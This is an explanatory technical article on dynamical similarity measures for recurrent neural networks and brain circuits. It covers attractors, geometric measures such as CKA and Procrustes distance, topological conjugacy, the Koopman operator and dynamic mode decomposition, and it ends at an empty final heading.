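# Comparing neural networks by their dynamics: dynamical similarity measures

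## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and measures of state geometry

Dynamical similarity measures compare two systems that change over time, such as two artificial neural networks, or a network and a brain area. They compare the rules that determine how each system's internal activity changes from one moment to the next. Older and more common methods compare the patterns of activity themselves.

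The usual objects of study are recurrent neural networks (RNNs). The units of an RNN feed their activity back into one another, so the network's activity depends on its own activity one step earlier as well as on the current input:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the network's state at step t, meaning the list of activity values of all its units, u(t) is the input, and F is the update rule that the network acquires in training. In the simplest kind, the "vanilla" RNN, the rule is

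x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + B u(t) + b)

where W holds the connection strengths among the units, B the strengths of the connections from the input, and b a constant offset for each unit. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of RNNs of this kind and of three more elaborate designs, whose gates control how much of the old state survives each step. The equations get longer, but all four designs fit the general form above.

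*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the set of variables that, together with the present input, determines what happens next without reference to past history. This set is known exactly for an RNN, but researchers have to judge what to include for a brain, since the next moment may depend on ion levels and neurotransmitters as well as on which neurons fire. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes the usual simplification, which keeps only the neurons' firing rates and is reasonable if those rates are enough to predict the changes of interest. Even this simplified state has from about a hundred to ten million variables, one for each neuron in the circuit.

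The state of a network with 50 units is a list of 50 numbers, which is a point in a 50-dimensional state space. As the network runs, the point moves, and the sequence of points it passes through is a trajectory. A vector field has an arrow at each point of the space showing where the rule would send the state next. A trajectory follows these arrows. In continuous time, each arrow is the velocity dx/dt.

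The arrows depend on the input. A system is autonomous if its input doesn't change and its next state depends only on its present state, and input-driven if an outside signal also affects its next state. Brain circuits are never fully autonomous, so Khona and Fiete use "effectively autonomous" conditions, in which the inputs stay constant and do not favour any candidate resting state over the others. The system's internal dynamics are the changes in state that the rule produces apart from the direct effect of the input.

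### Eigenvalues and fixed points

The simplest update rule multiplies the state by a number. Under x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t), a state that starts at 1 goes to 0.9, then 0.81, and halves about every seven steps. If the multiplier is 1.1, the state doubles about every seven steps. If it is 1, the state stays constant, and if it is −0.9, the state shrinks and changes sign at every step.

With many units, the number becomes a matrix A and the rule becomes x(t+1) = A x(t). An eigenvector of A is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Along that direction, the state after t steps is λ^t times what it was, as in the one-number case.

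A rotation of the plane by 36 degrees changes the direction of every vector, so it has no real eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues are the complex pair cos 36° ± i sin 36°, which have magnitude 1 and angles of plus and minus 36 degrees. The state moves around a circle and returns to its starting point after ten steps. Multiplying the matrix by 0.9 reduces the magnitude of the eigenvalues to 0.9, and the state then spirals inwards, shrinking to about 35 percent of its size with each full turn. The magnitude of an eigenvalue thus gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle gives the speed of oscillation.

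Trained networks are nonlinear, and no single matrix of this sort, acting on the state, describes them everywhere. Analysts therefore look for fixed points, states p that the rule leaves where they are, so that p = F(p, u). Close to such a point the rule is nearly linear:

x(t+1) − p ≈ J (x(t) − p)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at p. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, nearby states fall back to p. If one has magnitude above 1, states escape along that direction. (In continuous time the dividing line is a real part of zero.)

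The single-unit network x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)) illustrates this. Without input u(t), it has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. The derivative at 0 is 2, so a small deviation doubles at every step. At the outer two points it is about 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth at every step. Without input, any nonzero state therefore converges to one of the outer points. A single input pulse of +3 moves the state from the lower point to the upper one, so the unit can store one bit.

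In larger networks, researchers cannot derive the fixed points directly from the equations, so they search for them numerically. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) describes the standard method, which starts from states the trained network visits and adjusts each one to minimize the squared distance between x and F(x, 0). At some of the resulting points the state still changes very slowly, but most studies treat these as fixed points too.

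### Attractors and what they compute

Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The two outer points in the one-unit network are point attractors, which suit discrete memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a larger version, the three-bit flip-flop task. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random on three input channels, and the network must keep reporting the last pulse on each. The three outputs have eight possible combinations, and a representative trained network had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Between them lay saddle points, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. After a pulse, these saddle points route the state to the correct corner.

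A line attractor adds up evidence. The rule x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) has eigenvalue 1, so every value is a fixed point when the input is zero, and the current value is the running total of past inputs. In a network with more units, the state moves freely along one such direction and returns to the line if perturbed off it. Analysts therefore look for an eigenvalue close to 1. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* reports approximate line attractors, with largest eigenvalues of about 1, in RNNs trained to judge cause and effect. Khona and Fiete describe the same mechanism in the brain circuit that holds the eyes still, where brief movement commands shift activity to a new level that persists even in the dark.

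A ring attractor stores an angle, much as a line attractor stores a running total, and is best known for tracking head direction. Turning signals move the state around the ring, and the state stays in place when the turning stops. Khona and Fiete regard the mammalian head-direction circuit as among the most direct evidence for such attractors in the brain. The states of several thousand neurons lay on a one-dimensional ring and returned to it after natural disturbances, and the ring was the same in waking and REM sleep.

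On a limit cycle, by contrast, the state keeps moving round a closed loop at its own pace, and nearby states are drawn onto the loop. This makes limit cycles useful for producing rhythms. A pure rotation is not a limit cycle, because it has a circle at every radius and none of them attracts nearby states. Khona and Fiete show how close the two cases can be. In a ring of neurons, symmetric connections hold a bump of activity in place, while asymmetric connections make it travel. Both networks can pass through much the same loop of states, but without input the state stays where it is in the first network and moves round the loop in the second.

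### Measures of state geometry

Several established measures compare two networks by their state geometry, which is the distances and angles among each network's states. These measures use the states that both networks produce in response to the same m inputs. The first network's states form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and the second network's states form a matrix Y in the same way. The analyst subtracts the mean from each column. Each row of X corresponds to the same row of Y, but the columns have no such correspondence because the order of the units is arbitrary. Subtracting one matrix from the other would therefore give a large difference even for two copies of one network with the units in a different order.

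Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by first comparing inputs within each network. For every pair of inputs, it measures how different the two activity patterns are, which gives an m × m table with zeros on the diagonal. It then correlates the two networks' tables. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that this removes the need to match neurons in one brain with neurons in another, or with units in a model.

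Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the units in X and the weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and the score is the average of these correlations. Applying any invertible linear transformation to either network's states leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, consider that too permissive. They proved that no measure with this property can distinguish networks whose states span as many dimensions as there are inputs, which can easily happen in wide networks.

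Their alternative was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariation between every unit of one network and every unit of the other (up to a constant that cancels). Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be computed by multiplying corresponding entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and summing the results. These tables hold the dot products between each network's responses to all pairs of inputs, so CKA is closely related to RSA. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is unchanged by rotations, reflections and overall scaling. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures of its kind.

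Procrustes distance takes the more literal route of turning one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Q ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect without stretching. If the networks differ in size, the analyst first pads the smaller one with zeros or reduces both to the same number of dimensions. The best Q can be computed in closed form. Since d grows when the activity of both networks grows, many studies instead use the angle arccos(⟨X, YQ⟩ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)) at the best Q, where ⟨X, YQ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) sets out both versions.

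For activity that unfolds over time, each row stands for one moment in one condition, such as the tenth step after a certain stimulus. The measures still ignore the dynamics. If the rows of X and Y are shuffled into the same random order, every relation between one state and the next is destroyed in both networks, but all four scores stay the same. Each entry of YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY is a sum over rows, which does not depend on their order, so CKA and CCA do not change. The Procrustes formula adds the same squared differences in another order, and the entries of the two RSA tables are rearranged in the same way. Time is used only to decide which row of X to match with which row of Y.

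Two rotations show how much a similarity score can depend on how states are labeled. Suppose network A rotates by 36 degrees per step and network B by 108 degrees, both starting from the same point on the same circle. In ten steps, both visit the same ten points, A in one lap and B in three. CKA is 1 if the states are matched by position but 0 if they are matched by time step, because the two oscillations have different frequencies and so do not covary. Neither score shows that both systems rotate and that B rotates three times as fast, which is obvious from their rules. An analyst can also put a short stretch of activity into each row instead of a single moment, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* allows for such spatiotemporal patterns. The score then depends on the order of events within a stretch, but the method still compares patterns and does not estimate the rule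 behind them.

### Distance matrices and multidimensional scaling

Comparing a large collection of networks calls for a measure that behaves like a distance. Mathematicians call a measure d a metric if it meets three conditions:

- d(X, Y) = 0 exactly when X and Y are equivalent, which for Procrustes distance means that a rotation or reflection turns one into the other.
- d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
- d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z), the triangle inequality.

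Predicting one network's states from another's by linear regression fails the symmetry condition, because the quality of the fit depends on which network is predicted. Violations of the triangle inequality are easier to miss. Many studies have turned a correlation into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from 1, which can violate the inequality. For example, if three vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the dissimilarity is 0.13 for each neighboring pair but 0.5 between the first and last, nearly twice the sum of the other two. The angles themselves satisfy the triangle inequality, so Williams and colleagues recommend taking the arccos of the correlation.

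They also checked how often this happens in real data. Using one minus the mean regularised canonical correlation, they found that 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and about 10 percent of 100,000 sampled pairs of image-recognition networks were involved in at least one violation. Such violations matter for clustering, where two networks that are both close to a third should be close to each other.

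To compare many networks, the analyst computes the measure for every pair and records the results in a distance matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the distance between networks i and j. A matrix for a few hundred networks is too large to read, so most papers show a multidimensional scaling (MDS) plot. MDS represents each network as a point on the page and arranges the points so that the distances between them match the matrix as closely as possible. The plot's axes and orientation have no meaning, but it shows which networks are close together, for instance whether all those with one architecture form a cluster.

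Two dimensions are often too few for an MDS plot. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions represented the distances in their data faithfully, while two distorted them badly. A cluster in an MDS plot is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a good reason to check the distance matrix.

### The practical question

In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) list several reasons to compare networks, including testing a model against brain recordings, finding out whether two individuals' brains carry out a computation in the same way, and aligning recordings from different days for a brain-machine interface. They argue that geometric measures can mislead, because systems with equivalent dynamics can differ in geometry and systems with different dynamics can have similar geometry. They instead propose topological conjugacy as the standard, roughly a continuous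 relabelling of states that turns one system's trajectories into the other's.

Suppose an RNN solves a memory task, and its activity has a high CKA score with recordings from an animal's cortex during the same task. This score does not establish that the RNN and the brain area compute in the same way. Two RNNs that solve the task equally well may also compute differently.

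## What it means for two systems to have the same dynamics

Topological conjugacy, the standard that Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues propose, applies to two autonomous systems. Let f be the update rule of the first system and g the update rule of the second. The systems are topologically conjugate if some function h from the states of the first to the states of the second satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x

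and h is a homeomorphism. This means that h is continuous, pairs every state of one system with exactly one state of the other, and has a continuous inverse.

The equation means that taking a step in the first system and then using h to translate the result into a state of the second system gives the same state as translating x first and then taking a step in the second system. If the two results agree after one step from every state, they agree after any number of steps, since each step begins where the last one ended.

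*An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps* (Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic pair of chaotic systems on the interval from 0 to 1. The logistic map sends x to 4x(1 − x), and its graph is a smooth arch. The tent map sends x to 2x below 0.5 and to 2(1 − x) above 0.5, so its graph has a sharp peak. The function h(x) = (2/π) arcsin(√x) makes them conjugate. Starting from 0.25, the logistic map gives 0.75, which h sends to 2/3. Applying h first gives 1/3, which the tent map also sends to 2/3.

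The definition depends heavily on h being continuous. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) require only a one-to-one pairing of states, but such a pairing exists even between x → 0.9x and x → 1.1x. Both rules leave zero fixed and place every other state in an endless sequence that never repeats, so one could match the sequences arbitrarily. Continuity rules this out, because states that approach zero cannot correspond to states that move away from it. It also forces the two state spaces to have the same number of dimensions, so a network with 50 units and one with 100 are never conjugate over their whole state spaces, though they may be conjugate on smaller sets, such as their attractors.

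### Stronger and weaker versions

Topological conjugacy preserves fixed points, periodic orbits and the stability of fixed points. If p is a fixed point of f, then g(h(p)) = h(f(p)) = h(p), so h(p) is a fixed point of g. Applying the same argument to several steps at once shows that periodic orbits correspond to periodic orbits with the same period. Because h is continuous in both directions, stable fixed points also correspond to stable fixed points.

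Smooth conjugacy adds the condition that h and its inverse are differentiable. For systems with one variable, differentiating the defining equation at a fixed point p gives

h′(p) f′(p) = g′(h(p)) h′(p)

Since the inverse is differentiable too, h′(p) is not zero, and dividing by it gives f′(p) = g′(h(p)). With more variables, the derivatives are Jacobian matrices, and J_g = H J_f H⁻¹, where H is the Jacobian of h at p. J_f and J_g therefore have the same eigenvalues, so a smooth conjugacy preserves the rates of decay and the speeds of oscillation near every fixed point. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (He, 2026) proves the corresponding result in continuous time, where a smooth conjugacy also preserves how fast nearby states approach a limit cycle. If h is only a homeomorphism, the periods still match, but these rates may differ.

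Orbital equivalence drops the requirement that the two systems keep the same time. It applies to systems in continuous time, where f and g give velocities. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, state the smooth version as

H(x) f(x) = c(x) g(h(x))

where H(x) is the Jacobian of h at x and c(x) is a positive factor that may vary from state to state. After the change of coordinates, the arrows of the two systems point the same way but may differ in length. Two wheels that turn steadily at 36 and 108 degrees per second are orbitally equivalent, with h(x) = x and c = 1/3. They are not conjugate, because one takes ten seconds per turn and the other three and a third. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, draw the same line between conjugacy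 and what they call topological equivalence, which requires only a homeomorphism. In the smooth version, the eigenvalues at matching fixed points may differ by a common positive factor, so their ratios survive.

Semi-conjugacy keeps the timing but allows h to merge states. The function h must still be continuous and reach every state of the second system. For example, the doubling map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. The function h(x) = sin²(πx) translates it into the logistic map, but gives x and 1 − x the same value. Under doubling, the states 1/3 and 2/3 form an orbit of period two, but h sends both to 0.75, a fixed point of the logistic map. Semi-conjugacy suits cases where one system is a coarser copy of the other, such as when a large network contains the dynamics of a small one alongside other activity.

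Smooth conjugacy is the strongest of these relations. It implies topological conjugacy, which implies semi-conjugacy and, in continuous time, orbital equivalence. Neither of these last two implies the other, because orbital equivalence need not preserve timing and semi-conjugacy need not pair states one-to-one.

| Preserved? | Smooth conjugacy | Topological conjugacy | Orbital equivalence | Semi-conjugacy |
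|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| Stability of fixed points | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| Number of periodic orbits | yes | yes | yes | not always |
| Periods | yes | yes | no | may shorten |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | yes | no | no | no |

### Two decay rates, one conjugacy class

The rules f(x) = 0.9x and g(x) = 0.5x both shrink every state towards zero, the first slowly and the second fast. The function

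h(x) = sign(x) |x|^p, with p = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.58

makes them topologically conjugate. Multiplying x by 0.9 multiplies h(x) by 0.9^p, which is 0.5 by the choice of p. Starting from 1, the first system passes through 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and h translates these states into 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, exactly the states of the second system. The exponent p is also the number of steps that the first system needs to halve its state.

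The function does this by squeezing the region around zero. It sends 0.1 to about 0.00000026, and its slope at zero is 0, so its inverse has an infinite slope there. For any h that is differentiable at zero, differentiating the defining equation there gives 0.9 h′(0) = 0.5 h′(0), so h′(0) = 0 and the inverse of h is not differentiable at zero. The two systems are therefore not smoothly conjugate.

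The same is true of many other pairs. Glendinning and Simpson (2022), in *Normal forms, differentiable conjugacies and elementary bifurcations of maps*, consider continuous, increasing rules on the line that have continuous inverses. Two such rules are conjugate through an increasing h whenever they have the same number of fixed points and move states in the same direction in each corresponding gap between them. The proof builds h piece by piece. For the two decay rules, the first piece can be any continuous, increasing map from the segment between 0.9 and 1 onto the segment between 0.5 and 1. The defining equation then determines h on the next segment, from 0.81 to 0.9, and on every later one. Because the first piece is arbitrary, there are infinitely many valid choices of h.

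In the plane, a topological conjugacy can even remove oscillation. *Discrete holomorphic local dynamical systems* (2009) shows that spiralling decay is topologically conjugate to straight decay by matching one ring around the fixed point to another. The spiral that turns by 36 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step is therefore equivalent to plain halving, through an h that untwists the plane. Orientation still matters. On the line, x → −0.9x is not conjugate to x → 0.9x because it swaps the two sides of zero at every step.

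Mathematicians accepted this loss of detail deliberately. As Foreman and Gorodetski (2022) recount in *Anti-classification results for smooth dynamical systems*, Stephen Smale proposed in 1962 to classify systems by topological conjugacy. He considered smooth conjugacy too fine, partly because it preserves eigenvalues. For example, x → 0.9x and x → 0.9001x belong to different classes under smooth conjugacy. Two trained networks would almost never share all their eigenvalues exactly, so they would almost never count as the same under smooth conjugacy.

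### Conjugacy and "the same computation"

Godara and colleagues regard conjugacy as a formal version of the idea that two systems perform the same computation. The main argument for this view is that the coordinates of a neural state are arbitrary. Training can put the same attractors in different positions or give the same role to different units. A criterion that depended on these details would separate networks for reasons unrelated to how they work. Chen and colleagues conclude that two systems implement the same mechanism if they are smoothly orbitally equivalent.

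But a computation also involves inputs and outputs, which the definition of conjugacy leaves out. Without input, the one-unit memory x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)) is conjugate to itself under h(x) = −x, which swaps its two resting states, so conjugacy does not determine which state stands for 0 and which for 1. And if the input is weakened to a tenth of its strength, a pulse of +3 no longer moves the unit from its lower state to its upper one. The unit can then no longer store that bit, although its dynamics without input are unchanged.

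Decay rates are a more serious problem for networks that rely on memory. With no input, a perfect integrator follows x → x, and a slightly leaky one might follow x → 0.999x. The leaky integrator still holds about 90 percent of its value after 100 steps, so the two behave almost identically in a short task. They are not conjugate, because every state of the perfect integrator is a fixed point, while the leaky integrator has only one fixed point. Yet the leaky integrator is conjugate to x → 0.5x, which loses more than 90 percent of its value within four steps. This problem is common because trained networks usually have only approximate line attractors.

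Conjugacy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a disconnected unit with two resting states is added to a network. Each original attractor becomes two, so the new network is not conjugate to the original, even if their outputs are identical. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that two systems may produce similar outputs from similar inputs in a task-relevant part of their state spaces without being conjugate.

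Conjugacy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to perform the same computation in the ordinary sense. One remedy is to require h to preserve outputs as well, so that matching states give the same readout. If the readout is the state itself, h can only be the identity, and 0.9x and 0.5x are no longer equivalent. But this stricter criterion still classes the two nearly identical integrators as different, so capturing their similarity requires a measure of degree.

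### Skufca and Bollt's measure of defect

Skufca and Bollt (2008), in *A concept of homeomorphic defect for defining mostly conjugate dynamical systems*, proposed such a measure because models in science are rarely exact. The logistic map with factor 4 is conjugate to the tent map, but lowering the factor even slightly destroys the conjugacy. Skufca and Bollt keep the equation h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) and drop the condition that h must be a homeomorphism. They call any function that satisfies the equation a commuter, and compute it by repeatedly correcting an initial guess. They then measure how far the commuter is from being a homeomorphism:

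defect(h) = α₁ D_onto + α₂ D_one-to-one + α₃ D_cont + α₄ D_inverse

The four weights are non-negative and add up to 1. D_onto is the fraction of the second state space that h never reaches. D_one-to-one measures how much of the two spaces is involved in merging, which happens when h maps several states to the same one. D_cont is the size of the largest jump in h, and D_inverse is the size of the largest jump in its inverse, which appears as a flat stretch in the graph of h. A gap in the values of h indicates trajectories of the second system that the first cannot match, and merging indicates trajectories of the first that the second cannot match.

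With equal weights, two nearly conjugate tent maps had a defect of about 0.016. A map with one large and one small hump had a defect of about 0.074 when compared with a tent map of nearly the same height, but only about 0.009 when compared with a much shorter tent map, although the two graphs were further apart. Skufca and Bollt obtained this lower value by considering only the intervals where each map's states eventually remain. On those intervals, the two-humped map folds its states in much the same way as the short tent map.

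The score thus depends on the region and the weights that the analyst chooses. Swapping the two systems can also change it, so it is not a metric. A defect of zero does not prove conjugacy, because the measure can miss failures confined to sets of zero size. Skufca and Bollt worked only with one-dimensional examples and proved convergence of their procedure only for a family of tent maps. Like topological conjugacy, their measure is insensitive to rates. For example, 0.9x and 0.5x have a defect of zero because a homeomorphism connects them. Chen and colleagues instead measure the degree of orbital equivalence, by learning a smooth change of coordinates and averaging the cosine of the angle between the two systems' arrows.

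### Why a direct test is hard

A proposed h is easy to check by comparing h(f(x)) with g(h(x)) at many states x. Usually nobody knows h, and the candidates form an infinite-dimensional space of functions, as Godara and colleagues point out. An analyst can search only a limited family, such as polynomials or neural networks of a certain size, so a failed search may mean that the systems are not conjugate or that h lies outside the family. Even simple systems can require a strange h. Skufca and Bollt show a symmetric and a lopsided tent map whose conjugacy is strictly increasing from 0 to 1 but has slope zero at almost every point.

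Comparing invariants avoids the search and can show that two systems are not conjugate, but it generally can't show that they are. For example, a network with eight stable fixed points is not conjugate to one with six, but two networks with eight each may still differ elsewhere. Foreman and Gorodetski proved that smooth, invertible systems in two or more dimensions have no complete list of numerical invariants, meaning one that agrees for two systems exactly when they are conjugate. This holds even if computing the list may take a countably infinite number of steps. *Anti-classification for flows on two-tori* (2025) proves a similar result for orbital equivalence on the surface of a doughnut. These theorems cover all smooth systems, including very intricate ones, and some simpler classes do have complete classifications. Even so, *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning*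 (2025) argues that the classical theory is too rich a target for anyone who has only data.

Suppose an analyst records one finite trajectory from each of two systems with the same number of dimensions, at least two, and no state repeats. Some homeomorphism h maps each recorded state of the first system to the corresponding state of the second. Whatever rule f produced the first recording, the rule g(y) = h(f(h⁻¹(y))) reproduces the second and is conjugate to f by construction. The analyst therefore cannot use the recordings to rule out conjugacy without limiting how strongly h may bend the space. But a tight limit, such as allowing only rotations, excludes systems that are conjugate only through a curved h.

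## The Koopman operator and dynamic mode decomposition

Searching directly for the relabelling h is hard, so most dynamical similarity measures work with observables. An observable is any number computed from the state, such as one unit's activity, its square, or the product of two units' activities. The rule that updates all observables is linear even when the rule that updates the state is not, and linear rules are much easier to estimate and compare.

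For a system with update rule f, the Koopman operator K turns an observable u into a new observable Ku:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x))

The value of Ku at the present state is the value that u will have one step later. For example, if f(x) = 0.9x and u(x) = x², then Ku is 0.81x². For any observables u and v and any numbers a and b,

(K(au + bv))(x) = a u(f(x)) + b v(f(x)) = a (Ku)(x) + b (Kv)(x)

so K is linear. The proof uses no property of f. The price is that observables form an infinite-dimensional space, so K generally corresponds to an infinite matrix. If the system is noisy, Ku stands for the expected value of u at the next step, and K is still linear.

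### Eigenfunctions, eigenvalues and modes

An eigenfunction of K is a nonzero observable φ that K multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue:

φ(f(x)) = λ φ(x)

After t steps, φ is λ^t times what it was at the start, however complicated the trajectory.

*Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) proves that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and that its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Even the rule x → 0.9x therefore has infinitely many eigenvalues. The constant observable has eigenvalue 1, x has 0.9, x² has 0.81, x³ has 0.729, and so on.

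Often the state itself is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, x = φ₁(x) v₁ + φ₂(x) v₂ + …, where each v is a vector with one entry per unit. These vectors are the Koopman modes. The state after t steps is then

x(t) = λ₁^t φ₁(x(0)) v₁ + λ₂^t φ₂(x(0)) v₂ + …

A mode shows which units take part in a component of the activity, and its eigenvalue shows how that component decays or oscillates. The starting value of the eigenfunction sets the component's initial size.

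### A nonlinear system with an exact linear description

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a family of systems for which a few observables are enough. One member of the family is

x₁ → 0.9 x₁
x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁²

The square makes the rule nonlinear. But x₁² itself follows a simple rule, since (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁². With x₁, x₂ and x₁² as observables, the system becomes

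| Next value of | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| x₁² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Each row gives the weights on the three current values. All entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunctions for 0.9 and 0.81 are x₁ and x₁². The eigenfunction for 0.5 is x₂ − x₁², because (0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁²) − 0.81 x₁² = 0.5 (x₂ − x₁²).

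This gives a formula for the second variable at any time:

x₂(t) = 0.81^t x₁(0)² + 0.5^t (x₂(0) − x₁(0)²)

Starting from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the formula gives x₂ = 1.81 after one step and 1.1561 after two, which matches the original rule. The difference x₂ − x₁² halves at every step, so trajectories approach the parabola x₂ = x₁² faster than they move along it. The three-observable description is exact everywhere, while the Jacobian at the origin has only the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 and predicts well only near the origin.

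### Why small closed sets are rare

The three observables work because K turns each of them into a weighted sum of the same three. *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026) calls the space of all such weighted sums Koopman invariant. For most systems, no small set of observables that includes the state has this property. Under the logistic map, K turns x into 4x − 4x², and x² into a polynomial of degree four. Each application of K doubles the degree, so no finite list of powers of x that includes x has the property. In an RNN, K turns a unit's activity into a tanh of a weighted sum, and each further application nests another layer of weighted sums and tanhs inside it.

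Systems with several attractors pose a more basic obstacle. Brunton and colleagues argue that a system with several fixed points has no finite closed set that includes the state, because a linear system cannot have exactly two or three fixed points. This argument is incomplete, because a linear system can have a line of fixed points, and the original states may correspond to only a few of them. A fuller argument is possible for the one-unit memory x → tanh(2x), which has resting states at about ±0.96.

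Suppose a finite set of continuous observables were closed, with values z(x) and matrix A. Every trajectory settles at a fixed point, so A^t z(x) converges for every x. The limit is a linear function of z(x), so it varies continuously with x. But it equals z(0.96) for every positive x and z(−0.96) for every negative x, so continuity at zero requires z(0.96) = z(−0.96). Every observable in the set then has the same value at both resting states, and none of them can be used to read out the stored bit.

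A discontinuous observable avoids the problem. The sign of x never changes under this rule, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. A finite set of smooth functions can approximate the jump at zero but not reproduce it. An exact linear description may also exist within the region where all trajectories converge to a single fixed point, but it does not extend to the other regions.

A different difficulty is that chaotic systems can have too few eigenfunctions to describe every observable. Under the doubling map, K turns cos(2πx) into cos(4πx), then into cos(8πx), and after ten steps into a wave with 1,024 cycles. The frequency keeps doubling, and among observables with a finite mean square, only constants are eigenfunctions. For chaotic systems in general, Mezić and colleagues add to the sum over eigenfunctions an integral over a continuous range of values called the continuous spectrum.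 A finite matrix has only separate eigenvalues, so it can approximate this integral for a limited time but cannot represent it exactly.

### Dynamic mode decomposition, step by step

Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 to study mechanical systems without friction. Igor Mezić proposed using its spectrum to analyze data in 2005. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) came from fluid mechanics, where Peter Schmid first presented it in 2008 and published the now standard version in 2010. Clarence Rowley and colleagues connected the two lines of work in 2009. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, put the method in a general form with four steps:

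1. Collect pairs of states x_k and y_k = f(x_k), where y_k comes one step after x_k. Make the x_k the columns of a matrix X and the y_k the columns of a matrix Y. (The columns now stand for moments and the rows for units, the reverse of the layout used for CKA.)
2. Find the matrix A that minimizes ‖AX − Y‖, the least-squares error in predicting each next state. The solution is A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X.
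3. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular patterns of activity, ordered by how much of the data they account for. Keep the first r of them and express the rule in terms of these patterns, which gives the r × r matrix Ã = U_rᵀ Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã. For each nonzero λ, the vector Y V_r Σ_r⁻¹ w / λ is the corresponding mode, a pattern across all the units.

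Here r is the rank, and Ã is the fitted operator that later comparisons use. A rank that is too low discards part of the dynamics, while one that is too high adds spurious eigenvalues. To compare systems sampled at different rates, analysts can convert each eigenvalue to continuous time by dividing its logarithm by the time step. An eigenvalue of 0.9 with a 10-millisecond time step corresponds to a decay rate of about 10.5 per second.

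The pairs can come from more than one trajectory, which is convenient for experiments with many trials. Tu and colleagues pooled five runs of an experiment on the wake behind a blunt body and found a fourth oscillation, at about 352 cycles per second, that noise had hidden in a single run.

A perfect fit in step 2 is weak evidence that the matrix describes the system. Tu and colleagues prove that AX = Y holds exactly whenever all weights that make the columns of X sum to zero also make the columns of Y sum to zero. If the columns of X are linearly independent, only all-zero weights do this, so the condition always holds. With 100 units and 50 generic pairs, some matrix therefore fits the data perfectly whatever the rule f is, but it may predict new states poorly.

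Plain DMD uses only the units' activities as observables, so its result depends on where the data lie, and two recordings of the same system can give different fitted operators even without noise. In the two-variable example, if all the recorded states lie on the parabola x₂ = x₁², the second rule reduces to x₂ → 0.81 x₂, and DMD returns the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81. If a large sample is spread evenly over a square centered on the origin, DMD returns values close to 0.9 and 0.5, and its predictions of x₂ are off by about 0.31 x₁².

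### Chosen, implicit and learned observables

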